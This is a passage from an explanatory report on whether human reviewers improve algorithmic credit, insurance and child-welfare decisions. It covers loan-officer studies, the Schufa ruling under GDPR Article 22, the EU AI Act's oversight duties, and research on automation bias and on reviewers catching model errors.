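If cash flow is close to normal, the estimate will be close to average whether or not the cash flow figure is reliable. It makes sense to call and ask what happened when cash flow has collapsed, because the estimate then depends heavily on the explanation.

The unpredictable part of a decision may also include the officer's mood, or recorded facts that the imitation model missed. It is therefore only a rough measure of soft information, but it suggests that the officers were learning something useful on the phone.

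In the doctoral dissertation on which the paper is based, Liu points out that replacing the officers would mean losing the soft information they gather. To keep some of it, Liu trained the model only on loans made by the officers who were best at gathering it. The model then gave more weight to recorded facts that tended to accompany what those officers had learned. In the simulation, this model did better than both the officers and the original model. This is an argument for employing some good officers to provide training data rather than to review decisions.

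### Predicting how managers adjust a rating

*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) examines how managers at a large American commercial bank rated business borrowers. A scorecard model rated each borrower from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky), and a manager started from that rating to set the final one. Between 2010 and 2018, the managers left about 55% of 37,449 ratings unchanged, changed 28% to a riskier rating and changed 17% to a safer one.

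Harding and Vasconcelos trained several models to predict the final rating from the scorecard's rating, the borrower's accounts and other information in the bank's records. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It matched the manager's rating 95.9% of the time. Managers had changed 45% of the scorecard's ratings, so even if all the model's errors were among those, it reproduced at least 90% of the changed ratings.

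If a model can predict an adjustment from the bank's records, the manager probably didn't need private knowledge to make it. The bank could build such adjustments into the scorecard, and managers would then add something only when they made adjustments the model could not predict. At face value, private knowledge could have played a part in about one rating in 25. Harding and Vasconcelos conclude that it is hard to argue that managers are essential for this task.

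The forest seems to depend little on the human judgements in the records, such as the bank's grade for how well a borrower's management responded to a downturn. Leaving out these judgements, along with facts such as the borrower's industry, reduced the forest's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

A more serious problem is that the same firms appear repeatedly in the data. The 4,414 borrowers had an average of 8.5 ratings each, and some had more than 50. The researchers tested their models by hiding each fifth of the ratings in turn and predicting it from the rest. They do not report keeping each firm's ratings together. If a firm's ratings were split between the training and test data, the forest could identify the firm from its accounts and repeat a rating from another date, which would already reflect the manager's private knowledge. That would also explain why leaving out the graded opinions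 made so little difference. A test on firms left out of the training data would be much more convincing.

Harding and Vasconcelos also did not test whether the adjustments were any good. The data contain only 359 defaults, and the researchers built their model to copy the managers, which means it also copies their mistakes. The managers became more predictable over time, with the forest's accuracy rising from 91.2% in 2010 to 96.4% in 2018. The scorecard may have improved, or the managers may have come to rely on it more, but the data can't show which.

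The study gives little evidence that reviewers are inconsistent with one another. The forest's errors differed significantly from the average for 14 of 328 managers, and chance alone would produce about 16. But some of the Chinese officers consistently made larger loans than others, even though the lender had assigned their borrowers at random.

### Stable years, profit and pay

The car loans, the Chinese loans and the managers' ratings in these studies all date from fairly stable years before the pandemic, and models do best when new borrowers resemble past ones. People who want officers to keep the final say can fairly object on these grounds, even if Khoei overestimates how badly automated loans did after the pandemic began. But the objection supports keeping some underwriters in practice at judging loans more than it supports having them check every ordinary loan.

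They can also object to using profit as the measure, because some of it came from charging borrowers more interest. On a five-year loan, an extra 0.44 points of interest adds up to about 1.5% of the amount lent if the borrower pays to the end. Higher rates could therefore account for up to about half of the machine's 2.7-point advantage. Much of the rest presumably came from fewer defaults, which are good for borrowers too.

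Profit also doesn't measure the effect on people whom a lender refuses, and the evidence on that effect is mixed. Khoei cites research by Gao, Yi and Zhang in which automation gave high-risk borrowers more access to credit without raising defaults, while Indarte cites a study in which algorithmic lending made racial disparities worse. Harding and Vasconcelos add that a bank may have social goals, such as helping minority-owned businesses. A manager who departs from the most profitable decision is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

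The car lender could also have kept its underwriters and changed their incentives. It could have paid them less per contract and more for loan performance, or let interest rates rise gradually with the size of the loan instead of jumping at 125%. This might have closed part of the gap, but it is hard to know how much. The machine still earned 2.3 points more on loans near the line but not just below it. The commission gives underwriters a reason to bid low on those loans too, so incentives could explain some of that difference. Indarte asks whether incentives also explain the underwriters' poor results on complex loans, which may be easier to manipulate, and suggests checking whether the bunching below 125% is worse among those loans.

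The Chinese officers' behavior suggests that incentives are not the whole explanation. Their bonuses depended on revenue from the loans they approved, yet they reacted to one alarming figure by lending too little to good borrowers, which probably reduced their own pay.

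## The dispute over human review required by law

Profit and defaults can show whether loan officers improve on a model, but lawmakers who require human review often have a different concern. In their view, a lender or insurer that refuses someone owes that person a human reviewer who will hear an objection, can change the decision and will answer for it. On this view, the duty would hold even if review did not improve average accuracy, much as a court owes a defendant a hearing even when the verdict looks obvious.

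The way credit scores work helps explain this view. A credit bureau groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as they did. The prediction can be accurate for the group but wrong for one of its members. The German bank's rules treated the retiring man with the severance payment like anyone else without a current income. An objection lets the applicant explain why he or she doesn't fit the group.

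### When a credit score is itself the decision

The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

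There are three exceptions. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

A bank might try to avoid these requirements by having an employee confirm every refusal. A credit bureau can similarly argue that it only supplies a score and leaves the decision to the bank. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered the bureau's argument in a case about Schufa.

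A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after Schufa gave it negative information about her. She asked Schufa to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with Schufa, and OQ went to court.

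In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". A score that plays a determining role in whether a bank lends is therefore itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies.

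The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, Schufa would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally doesn't have that information. OQ could then object to the refusal, but without knowing how the score was produced.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding about how banks use the score. That finding could differ between banks, or even within one, since the German risk analysts had far more discretion than the front-desk advisers.

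### Oversight duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of its rule on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

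Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the Act contains the first EU rule to name a psychological bias, automation bias. They criticise how the Act divides responsibility. Automation bias depends partly on the screen the provider designs, but also on workload, training and working conditions, which the bank or insurer controls. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these firms should nevertheless have to address the causes they control. They also warn that providers may do no more than add a notice about bias to the instructions.

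The duties cover only some credit and insurance systems. The table combines the Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness or calculates a credit score | Yes |
| Detects financial fraud | No |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
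| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, or calculates the payment | No |
| Handles complaints about decisions on loans or life and health insurance | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assesses a person's eligibility for public healthcare benefits on behalf of an authority | Yes |

The credit rules concern natural persons, so they would not cover a system that rates companies, such as the one the trade creditors used. Allianz's systems for spoiled food and pet insurance also fall outside the list. More surprisingly, the list omits systems that check whether a health insurer should pay for an operation, although a mistake there could harm the patient more than a mistake in the insurer's pricing model, which is classed as high-risk. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to listed industries, so it could still apply to a fully automated refusal of a claim.

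The high-risk duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. They were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date. What counts as high-risk may also change, because the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Some exemptions depend on a person checking the output. The European Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise exemptions of this kind because people may rely too heavily on a system that is only supposed to support them. If the official reads only the summary, that reason for the exemption no longer holds.

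### A clinician's decision in California

California requires a person to act before a health insurer refuses care, whether or not the patient objects. Under the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

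California's rule protects patients who would never appeal, whereas Article 22's right to human intervention helps only those who use it. A clinician who signs refusals without looking at the patient's file would break California's rule, but a regulator would have to find out.

### Why required review may backfire

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like these offer little protection and can make matters worse. He collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, of which 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He writes mainly about government but notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere.

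He first argues that an organisation can avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. A right to human intervention after a decision is also weak, because it helps only people who know about it, have the means to use it and can wait for the result.

Human review can still fail when reviewers have real discretion, because they may use it badly. Green cites studies in which people followed inaccurate recommendations and discounted accurate ones. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

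Under rules that require "meaningful" review, the reviewer should also understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But Green cites evidence that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that training does not eliminate automation bias. Organisations usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

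If reviewers cannot do what the rules require, the rules give people false confidence in the system. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does, someone has to show that judges can tell when to ignore it.

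Review can also shift blame to the people with the least control. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. A bank's managers could similarly blame a front-desk adviser over a red light that the managers' own rules had produced.

The argument that poor review creates false confidence is convincing, but the claim that review is nearly always poor is harder to accept for lending, where the trade creditors got better results with more discretion. Green himself cites the Allegheny County hotline, where staff overrode many errors. The evidence about judges also depends partly on what counts as a bad override, since a judge may have to consider things a risk score leaves out.

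Green makes a stronger case against European and British guidance that treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really deciding. The system described earlier made 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If a bank wanted its reviewers to override 100 of those decisions to prove their independence, even a perfect reviewer would have to reverse 50 correct decisions after fixing the 50 errors. That would leave as many errors as no review at all. Green describes no such quota in the guidance, but a bank worried about Article 22 would have a reason to set one.

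The Schufa ruling, which came a year after Green's article, weakens his point that the rules are easy to avoid. If a credit score determines the result, Article 22 still applies even when a bank employee signs the decision. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even when the employee has real power to decide differently. They conclude that a firm could meet all of the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

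### Testing the review before using the system

Green wants the institution to first justify in writing why it should use the system at all. He doesn't propose letting the systems run without people. Some uses would be unacceptable to him however accurate the system was. For the rest, whether to use the system would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is.

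A trustworthy system could make most decisions that need little discretion. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone by default, and the institution could give them the system's advice only if research showed that the advice improved their decisions.

The institution would then have to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests laboratory tests with laypeople, because these are quick and cheap, followed by tests with the professionals who would use the system. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the written justification before the institution could use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch.

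Under this scheme a lender could probably automate routine car loans, which fits the results of the American experiment on them. Unusual applications need more discretion, so a person would decide them, without seeing a score unless tests supported providing one. Public approval is harder to arrange for a private bank, though a financial regulator could take on that role. Because a bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, the tests would be least informative about wrongful refusals, the errors that the right to object is meant to correct.

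### Proving automation bias

If a reviewer confirms a refusal that later turns out to be wrong, the reviewer may have trusted the system too much, but people also misjudge files when they work without software.

Suppose 100 reviewers read the same file. 20 of them would wrongly refuse the applicant without a recommendation, and 50 would do so after seeing a wrong one. If the same 20 would have made the mistake in either case, the recommendation caused the other 30 refusals. A court usually has only one refusal in front of it, and nobody can tell from a single refusal whether the recommendation caused it.

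Laux and Ruschemeier explain that establishing a psychological bias usually takes evidence from many decisions, and often an experiment. Recreating a firm's review process as an experiment for one lawsuit would probably cost too much. A standard test of individual reviewers might be cheaper, but there isn't one for automation bias, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious social bias predicts behaviour.

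There may also be no agreed right answer. In one of their examples, a provider's fairness rule for a hiring system says each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer may still regard the selection as fair because there are so few candidates, and a court applying discrimination law could use a different standard. If the reviewer accepts the selection, it is unclear whether that is an error at all, let alone one caused by automation bias.

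The AI Act's reference to awareness of automation bias adds a further difficulty, because awareness is a state of mind. A reviewer can also know about the bias and still be prone to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so a warning that has no effect should not be enough. For now, they think the most practical evidence is an expert's assessment of the conditions in which reviewers worked.

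Good records would help the expert. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest checking time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention. A clinician who signs 60 refusals in an hour spends an average of one minute on each, which is too short to read a long medical record. A longer interval is much weaker evidence that the clinician read the record, since he or she may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call. A log of the documents the clinician opened would help show whether the record was read.

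Override rates become useful when a firm compares them. If it assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 5% of them while a colleague overrides none, at least one of the two is making avoidable mistakes, provided both have handled enough cases to rule out chance. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities. He also cites research in which results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. If the firm saved that first decision, it could see how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, though it would still have to find out whether the changes were for the better.

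A regulator could use such records to investigate an insurer whose clinicians never disagree with its software. They are less useful to an individual refused applicant, who can't easily get the firm's data. But it can be enough for the applicant to reach someone who can reverse the refusal and show that it was wrong, without proving automation bias.

### What is left if reviewers rarely catch errors

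If Green is right that reviewers rarely catch errors on their own, review cannot serve as quality control or justify permitting a system that would otherwise be too inaccurate. It would also offer little protection against discrimination, which often shows only across many files that no single reviewer sees together.

The right to contest is easier to defend, because the applicant adds information. Much of the research Green cites tests whether people can judge a recommendation from the material in front of them. A bank employee who learns about a severance payment from the customer has an easier task. The employee needs the authority to change the result, which the front-desk advisers lacked. The customer needs to know roughly why the bank refused, which is why the information rights in the Schufa ruling matter so much.

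The effect on average accuracy could still be tiny. Suppose 30 of the system's 50 errors are wrongful refusals, one in five of those applicants objects, and the reviewer reverses four of the six refusals. If the reviewer doesn't also give in to unfounded objections, errors fall from 50 to 46. Four people get loans that the bank should have offered them, but 24 others who were wrongly refused never object. Green's complaint that this right puts the burden on the person harmed is correct, and better reviewers would not remove that burden.

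Some applicants may value a hearing even if the decision stays the same, which is reasonable when the hearing could have changed it. A hearing that could not change the decision may do harm, because the applicant might otherwise have spent the time making a formal complaint or applying to another lender.

An employee who had the time and authority to reconsider an objection can be held accountable for that decision. But a reviewer can't reasonably be held accountable for the whole system after spending a minute on each case under fixed rules, and naming that reviewer may shield the executives who bought the system and set the workload. Regulators can hold a firm responsible for an automated decision without a reviewer's signature, so accountability is a better argument for Green's written justification than for having someone sign every refusal.

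Green's objection applies more strongly to California's rule than to the right to contest, because the rule depends on clinicians noticing a bad refusal before the patient has had a chance to respond. The rule could still discourage an insurer from refusing care on a large scale, even if its clinicians seldom disagreed with the software, because every refusal takes some of a clinician's paid time, while software alone could issue thousands at almost no cost. At a minute per case, however, the added cost would be small.

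## Whether reviewers can tell when the system is wrong

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if most of the decisions reviewers override are wrong, so much of the dispute is about whether reviewers can recognize the system's errors. Reviewers who can are useful even if they would do worse than the model on their own, while those who can't will overturn correct decisions, however much they know about the customer.

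When errors are rare, a reviewer with some ability to spot them can still make the results worse. In the earlier example of 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. A reviewer who overrides 20% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones has some idea where the errors are, but would correct 10 errors and add 95, leaving 135 instead of 50.

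### Deciding twice on the same loan

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports a field experiment on microloans (very small loans) that tested whether reviewers can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Evaluators first decided on an application by themselves, then received an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main signals behind its recommendation.

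The final decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone, counting both good loans approved and bad ones refused. To measure this, the researchers must have known or estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes. Fewer qualified applicants were refused, with no significant increase in risky approvals.

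Lu reports that seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. According to the summary of the experiment on Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing the rationale increased the value of working together when evaluators had rich information and reduced it when they had little. One possible reason is that an evaluator with little information has nothing to check the rationale against, so it only makes the recommendation more persuasive.

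The order of the decisions may also matter. Evaluators who had already committed to an answer knew when the algorithm disagreed with them and had a reason to ask why. Many lenders show the recommendation first, and their reviewers may not do as well. But reviewers who decide before seeing the recommendation have to assess every application in full, which gives up most of the time the software could have saved.

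### Reasons that do not fit the recommendation

Evaluators were best at judging when to disagree with the algorithm if its rationale was inconsistent, which Wang, Zhang and Lu call "algorithm self-contradiction". Such an inconsistency could expose an error.

Suppose a model adds up points and recommends refusing anyone who scores below zero. It gives one applicant 3 points for six years with the same employer and 2 for never missing a payment, then takes off 6 because she changed her phone number last week. Her total is −1, so the model recommends refusing her, even though most of the reasons on the screen favour approval. The reviewer calls her employer and learns that the company has just given her a work phone. Without the deduction she would score 5.

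A second applicant loses 3 points for missed payments and 2 for having started his job last month, and nothing counts in his favor. Even if the reviewer found a good explanation for either one, the applicant's score would still be below zero.

In the first case the recommendation depends on a single factor, so one mistake can more easily change the result, and the reviewer knows what to check. The Chinese loan officers whom Liu studied used alarming accounting figures similarly, to decide where to ask questions. But conflicting reasons don't prove that the model is wrong. People who change their phone number just before borrowing may in fact default more often. The reviewer needs some way to find out whether the model is mistaken or the pattern is real, which would fit the finding that the rationale helped only when evaluators had plenty of information.

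Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that differences in how people and the algorithm make decisions led to more disagreement but not to better final decisions. This casts doubt on the explanation given by Woo and colleagues, who attribute the LendingClub reviewers' success to the fact that they processed the same information differently from the algorithm. Reviewers who weigh the facts differently will raise objections, but that difference alone is no reason to expect the objections to be right.

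If conflicting reasons are the useful signal, software could probably detect them too. A lender could then send only the applications with conflicting reasons to reviewers, who would still be needed to resolve the conflicts.

### How much disagreement is useful

Lu warns that too much disagreement made decisions worse. One would expect this if reviewers start with the most doubtful-looking recommendations and then move on to less obvious ones. The figures below are invented and continue the example of a system with 50 errors in 1,000 cases.

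| Total overrides | Correct overrides among the latest 20 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 |
| 20 | 15 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 60 | 6 | 48 |
| 80 | 3 | 62 |

After 60 overrides, the reviewer has been right 31 times and wrong 29 times, so there are still two fewer errors than without review. A manager who looked only at those totals might encourage the reviewer to keep going, even though the last 20 overrides added a net eight errors. A reviewer should stop when the next override is more likely to be wrong than right, even if most of the earlier ones were right.

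The best number of overrides therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the system. A single quota would prevent the reviewers who can spot the most errors from correcting all of them, and would lead weaker reviewers to guess which decisions to override.

### Extensive information and explanations together

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) report a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw explanations of its decisions. Evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone.

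The evaluators did much worse than the machine when they worked without it. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports a default rate of 10.6% for people using the larger data set and 5.2% for the machine using the same data. The rate was nearly 12.8% before the company introduced AI. The article also reports a 2.5% drop from adding the explanation, which probably means percentage points, since it calls the fall from 12.8% to 10.6% a 2% improvement. Subtracting that from the machine's rate would leave about 2.7%.

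So people who underwrote loans that defaulted twice as often as the machine's could still improve its decisions, but Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's car loan experiment could not test this.

Lu and Zhang think the combination of an explanation and more information made evaluators reconsider the application, because the explanation drew their attention to a new fact and they connected it with others they had overlooked. For example, a reviewer might see that a model has counted several large purchases against an applicant, remember that the applicant runs a shop, and realise that the purchases could be stock. A reviewer with the explanation but little information would not know about the shop, and one with a long file but no explanation might never have thought about the purchases.

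The two experiments partly disagree. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators with extensive information but no explanations added nothing, whereas Wang, Zhang and Lu report a benefit from collaboration and say that the rationale increased this benefit when information was rich. They also describe different kinds of improvement. Approving good applicants whom the machine would have refused barely changes a default rate. If a machine approves 800 loans and 40 default, the rate is 5%, and approving 20 more people who all repay lowers it only to 4.9%. A fall of 2.5 points would mean that evaluators had mostly caught risky borrowers whom the machine would have approved. Lu's account of the other experiment emphasises good borrowers whom the machine would have refused.

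The different measures could explain part of this. Evaluators who approved good applicants the system had rejected would seem to add almost nothing if the researchers measured only defaults.

It is unclear whether the two papers use the same loans. Lu and Zhang worked on both, and the designs are very similar. *The Power of Disagreement* cites the other paper, but that does not show whether the data overlap. It is safer to treat them as one line of evidence than as two independent confirmations. If the loans are the same, the difference in results will need a better explanation.

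### Faulty scores at a child-welfare hotline

The Allegheny County hotline offers a comparison from ordinary practice, where trained staff handled reports about real families. A software fault often caused database queries to return zero for families that did have a relevant history. As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, staff could still see the correct information in the county's records, and they also had the details of the call. Staff made decisions on 11,802 reports in the periods before and after the county introduced the tool.

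When the displayed risk score was between 11 and 15 out of 20, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been justified, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

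Cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label were investigated at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. It was only in the highest score range that they were clearly less likely to investigate such cases. It may be easier to notice a record that the score missed than to work out that nothing in the records supports a high score.

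The staff also overrode 43% of mistaken "mandatory" labels, only about one and a half times the rate at which they passed over cases that deserved the label (29%). If a system made one error in 20 cases, that difference would be far too small to make review worthwhile. The comparison is a little unfair to the staff, though, because a visit is not always the right decision even when the label is correct.

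The staff may have read the records and reached their own view, as they had before the tool existed, without noticing that anything was wrong with the software. That protects families just as well, but it limits what a lender can learn from the study. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the displayed scores mainly against the scores that the same model would have produced from correct data. The staff could make up for missing or wrong inputs, but this comparison does not establish whether they could recognise a bad prediction made from correct inputs. Most of a credit model's errors may be of this second kind.

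The tool showed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have revealed the fault immediately, but might also have looked like a complete summary and led staff to stop opening the records. Lu and Zhang found that explanations helped evaluators, but only when the evaluators also had extensive information. A bank that replaced the full file with a short list of reasons would remove the information that made the explanations useful.

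### Reviewers who object in the wrong places

Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Monitors who intervened at random would override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so monitors like these do worse than chance at choosing when to intervene.

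This doesn't necessarily mean the monitors were careless. The hardest cases for a model can also be the hardest for a person. If neither has the important fact, the model may be far off and the monitor has no reason to object. In an easier case, the monitor has an opinion and may change a recommendation that was already close to right. Monitors could also be swayed by the bad recommendation, which would be automation bias. Better information would help when a fact is missing but might not cure automation bias.

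Radiologists have made the opposite mistake, giving AI predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped.

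In lending, that second mistake could work as follows. Suppose 10% of applicants default, and a recent missed payment doubles the odds of default from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. A reviewer sees the missed payment in the file and correctly raises the estimate. The model then gives a warning based on the same missed payment. If the reviewer treats the warning as new evidence and doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 4:9, or about 31%. The reviewer may then refuse a loan that the model, which counted the missed payment once, would have approved. An explanation that named the missed payment would at least give the reviewer a chance to notice the overlap.

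Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is usually better to have a person or the AI decide each case alone than to have a person decide with the AI's help. Wang, Zhang and Lu's results suggest that the errors can be reduced, at least among loan evaluators who have rich information and can see a rationale.

A reviewer may also ignore the score almost entirely. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a predicted likelihood of admission, from 1 to 10, beside each application. The researchers built two models with the same inputs and similar accuracy but trained them on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show.

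Showing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models' scores were far apart, so arbitrary differences between models had little effect on who got in. But officers who hardly respond to a score avoid its errors and also lose most of its useful information. That may suit a university that uses the score mainly to decide which applications to read first, but it would disappoint a lender that bought a model to make its lending more accurate. The experiment also can't show whether the officers recognised wrong scores, because admission has no single correct answer to check them against.

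### Unequal treatment

Some reviewers make an algorithm's effects less unequal. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others on the same Allegheny hotline, where the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone but was 9% with staff decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the periods before and after the tool's introduction and found no significant change in racial disparities. Both results can be true, because the algorithm alone could have widened the gap while staff kept it near its earlier level.

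In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that judges' overrides made racial disparities in pretrial detention worse, the same problem that Green raises about judges.

The results from microlending are also mixed. Lu and Zhang report smaller gender gaps in decisions by evaluators who reconsidered applications with extensive information and explanations. But Lu's *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* summarises a microloan study by Hu, Huang, Li and Lu in which human evaluators favoured women, partly from preference and partly because of beliefs about who would repay. In simulations, removing either source of bias made lending fairer and more profitable. Machine-learning models trained on the evaluators' biased decisions still reduced some of the bias.

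A reviewer who is good at spotting wrong predictions may be no help against discrimination, because the model may have learned its bias from the reviewer's own past decisions.

### Why the studies reach different answers

The most useful difference between the studies is what reviewers could see. Hotline staff had records that were misread when the faulty score was calculated. The microloan evaluators did best when they had both the algorithm's reasons and enough information to question them. Costello and colleagues' trade creditors had information about private firms that the scoring service lacked. In each case the reviewer could check the output. A German front-desk adviser who sees only a red light has very little to check it against unless the customer explains what the system missed.

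Reviewers with the right information don't always use it, so access to information can only be part of the answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers acted on an AI's recommendations. The officers contributed more to profit when they collected and used more soft information, but less when they had conflicts of interest, distrusted algorithms or were mentally tired.

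The size of that contribution is uncertain. A discussant of *The value of Man in AI and Man* points out that the researchers could not observe what the lender would have earned by following the AI, so they estimated it. They assumed, among other things, that a borrower was equally likely to default under the officer's decision and the AI's. If an officer halves a recommended loan and the borrower repays it, the method assumes the borrower would have repaid the larger loan too, so the officer's caution looks like lost profit.

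Expertise may affect which explanations help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 user studies. Experts rely less on local explanations, which give the reasons for one recommendation, because they can often decide from the raw data. They are more interested in global explanations, which describe how the model works overall.

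That seems to conflict with the microloan results, where reasons for individual recommendations helped. Perhaps a doctor can read one patient's measurements quickly, whereas a loan evaluator with a very large data set needs guidance on where to look. Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictions throughout this research. In some studies, showing evidence against a recommendation made users think longer, while in others it only added to their workload. They blame vague task descriptions, studies without a realistic context, and too little testing with the systems' intended users. A lender should therefore test an explanation on its own reviewers before relying on it.

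Hotline staff also had expertise from learning to make decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Someone who has always started from the score may never learn to assess a file without it. If so, a lender's correction rate could fall slowly as experienced reviewers leave, even if the software and rules stay the same.

The type of task matters too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the facts. Studies of algorithm aversion mostly involve forecasts, such as who will succeed on a business course. A loan decision is a forecast, so even a careful reviewer can't look up the answer. Many insurance decisions involve facts that already exist, such as whether the power failed or whether the policy covers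 spoiled food. Claims reviewers should have a better chance of catching errors about these facts, provided they open the documents. But none of these experiments involved insurance claims, and the radiologists show that people can also give a system too little weight when making a diagnosis.

Microloan evaluators found some of the algorithm's errors even though each loan was a small decision. Higher stakes should still make reviewers more careful, and people responding to imaginary calls in a laboratory might not behave like hotline staff, whose mistakes could leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automation, while having to answer to others made them rely on it less.

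A lender can also try to make reviewers feel more responsible. In an experiment still under review, Lu, Ware, Raghu and Shao used a prompt that presented microloan evaluators as the primary authority. The evaluators processed information more deeply and used the AI's recommendations more selectively. In a summary of the work, Lu claims only that their decisions did not get worse, not that they improved.

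Finally, reviewers learn from the errors they see. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it repeat the same mistake. Reviewers learn when to doubt a system that fails often and in a recognisable way, but they get little practice at spotting errors that occur once in 100 cases. With loans, they may not find out about a mistake until the borrower defaults months later.

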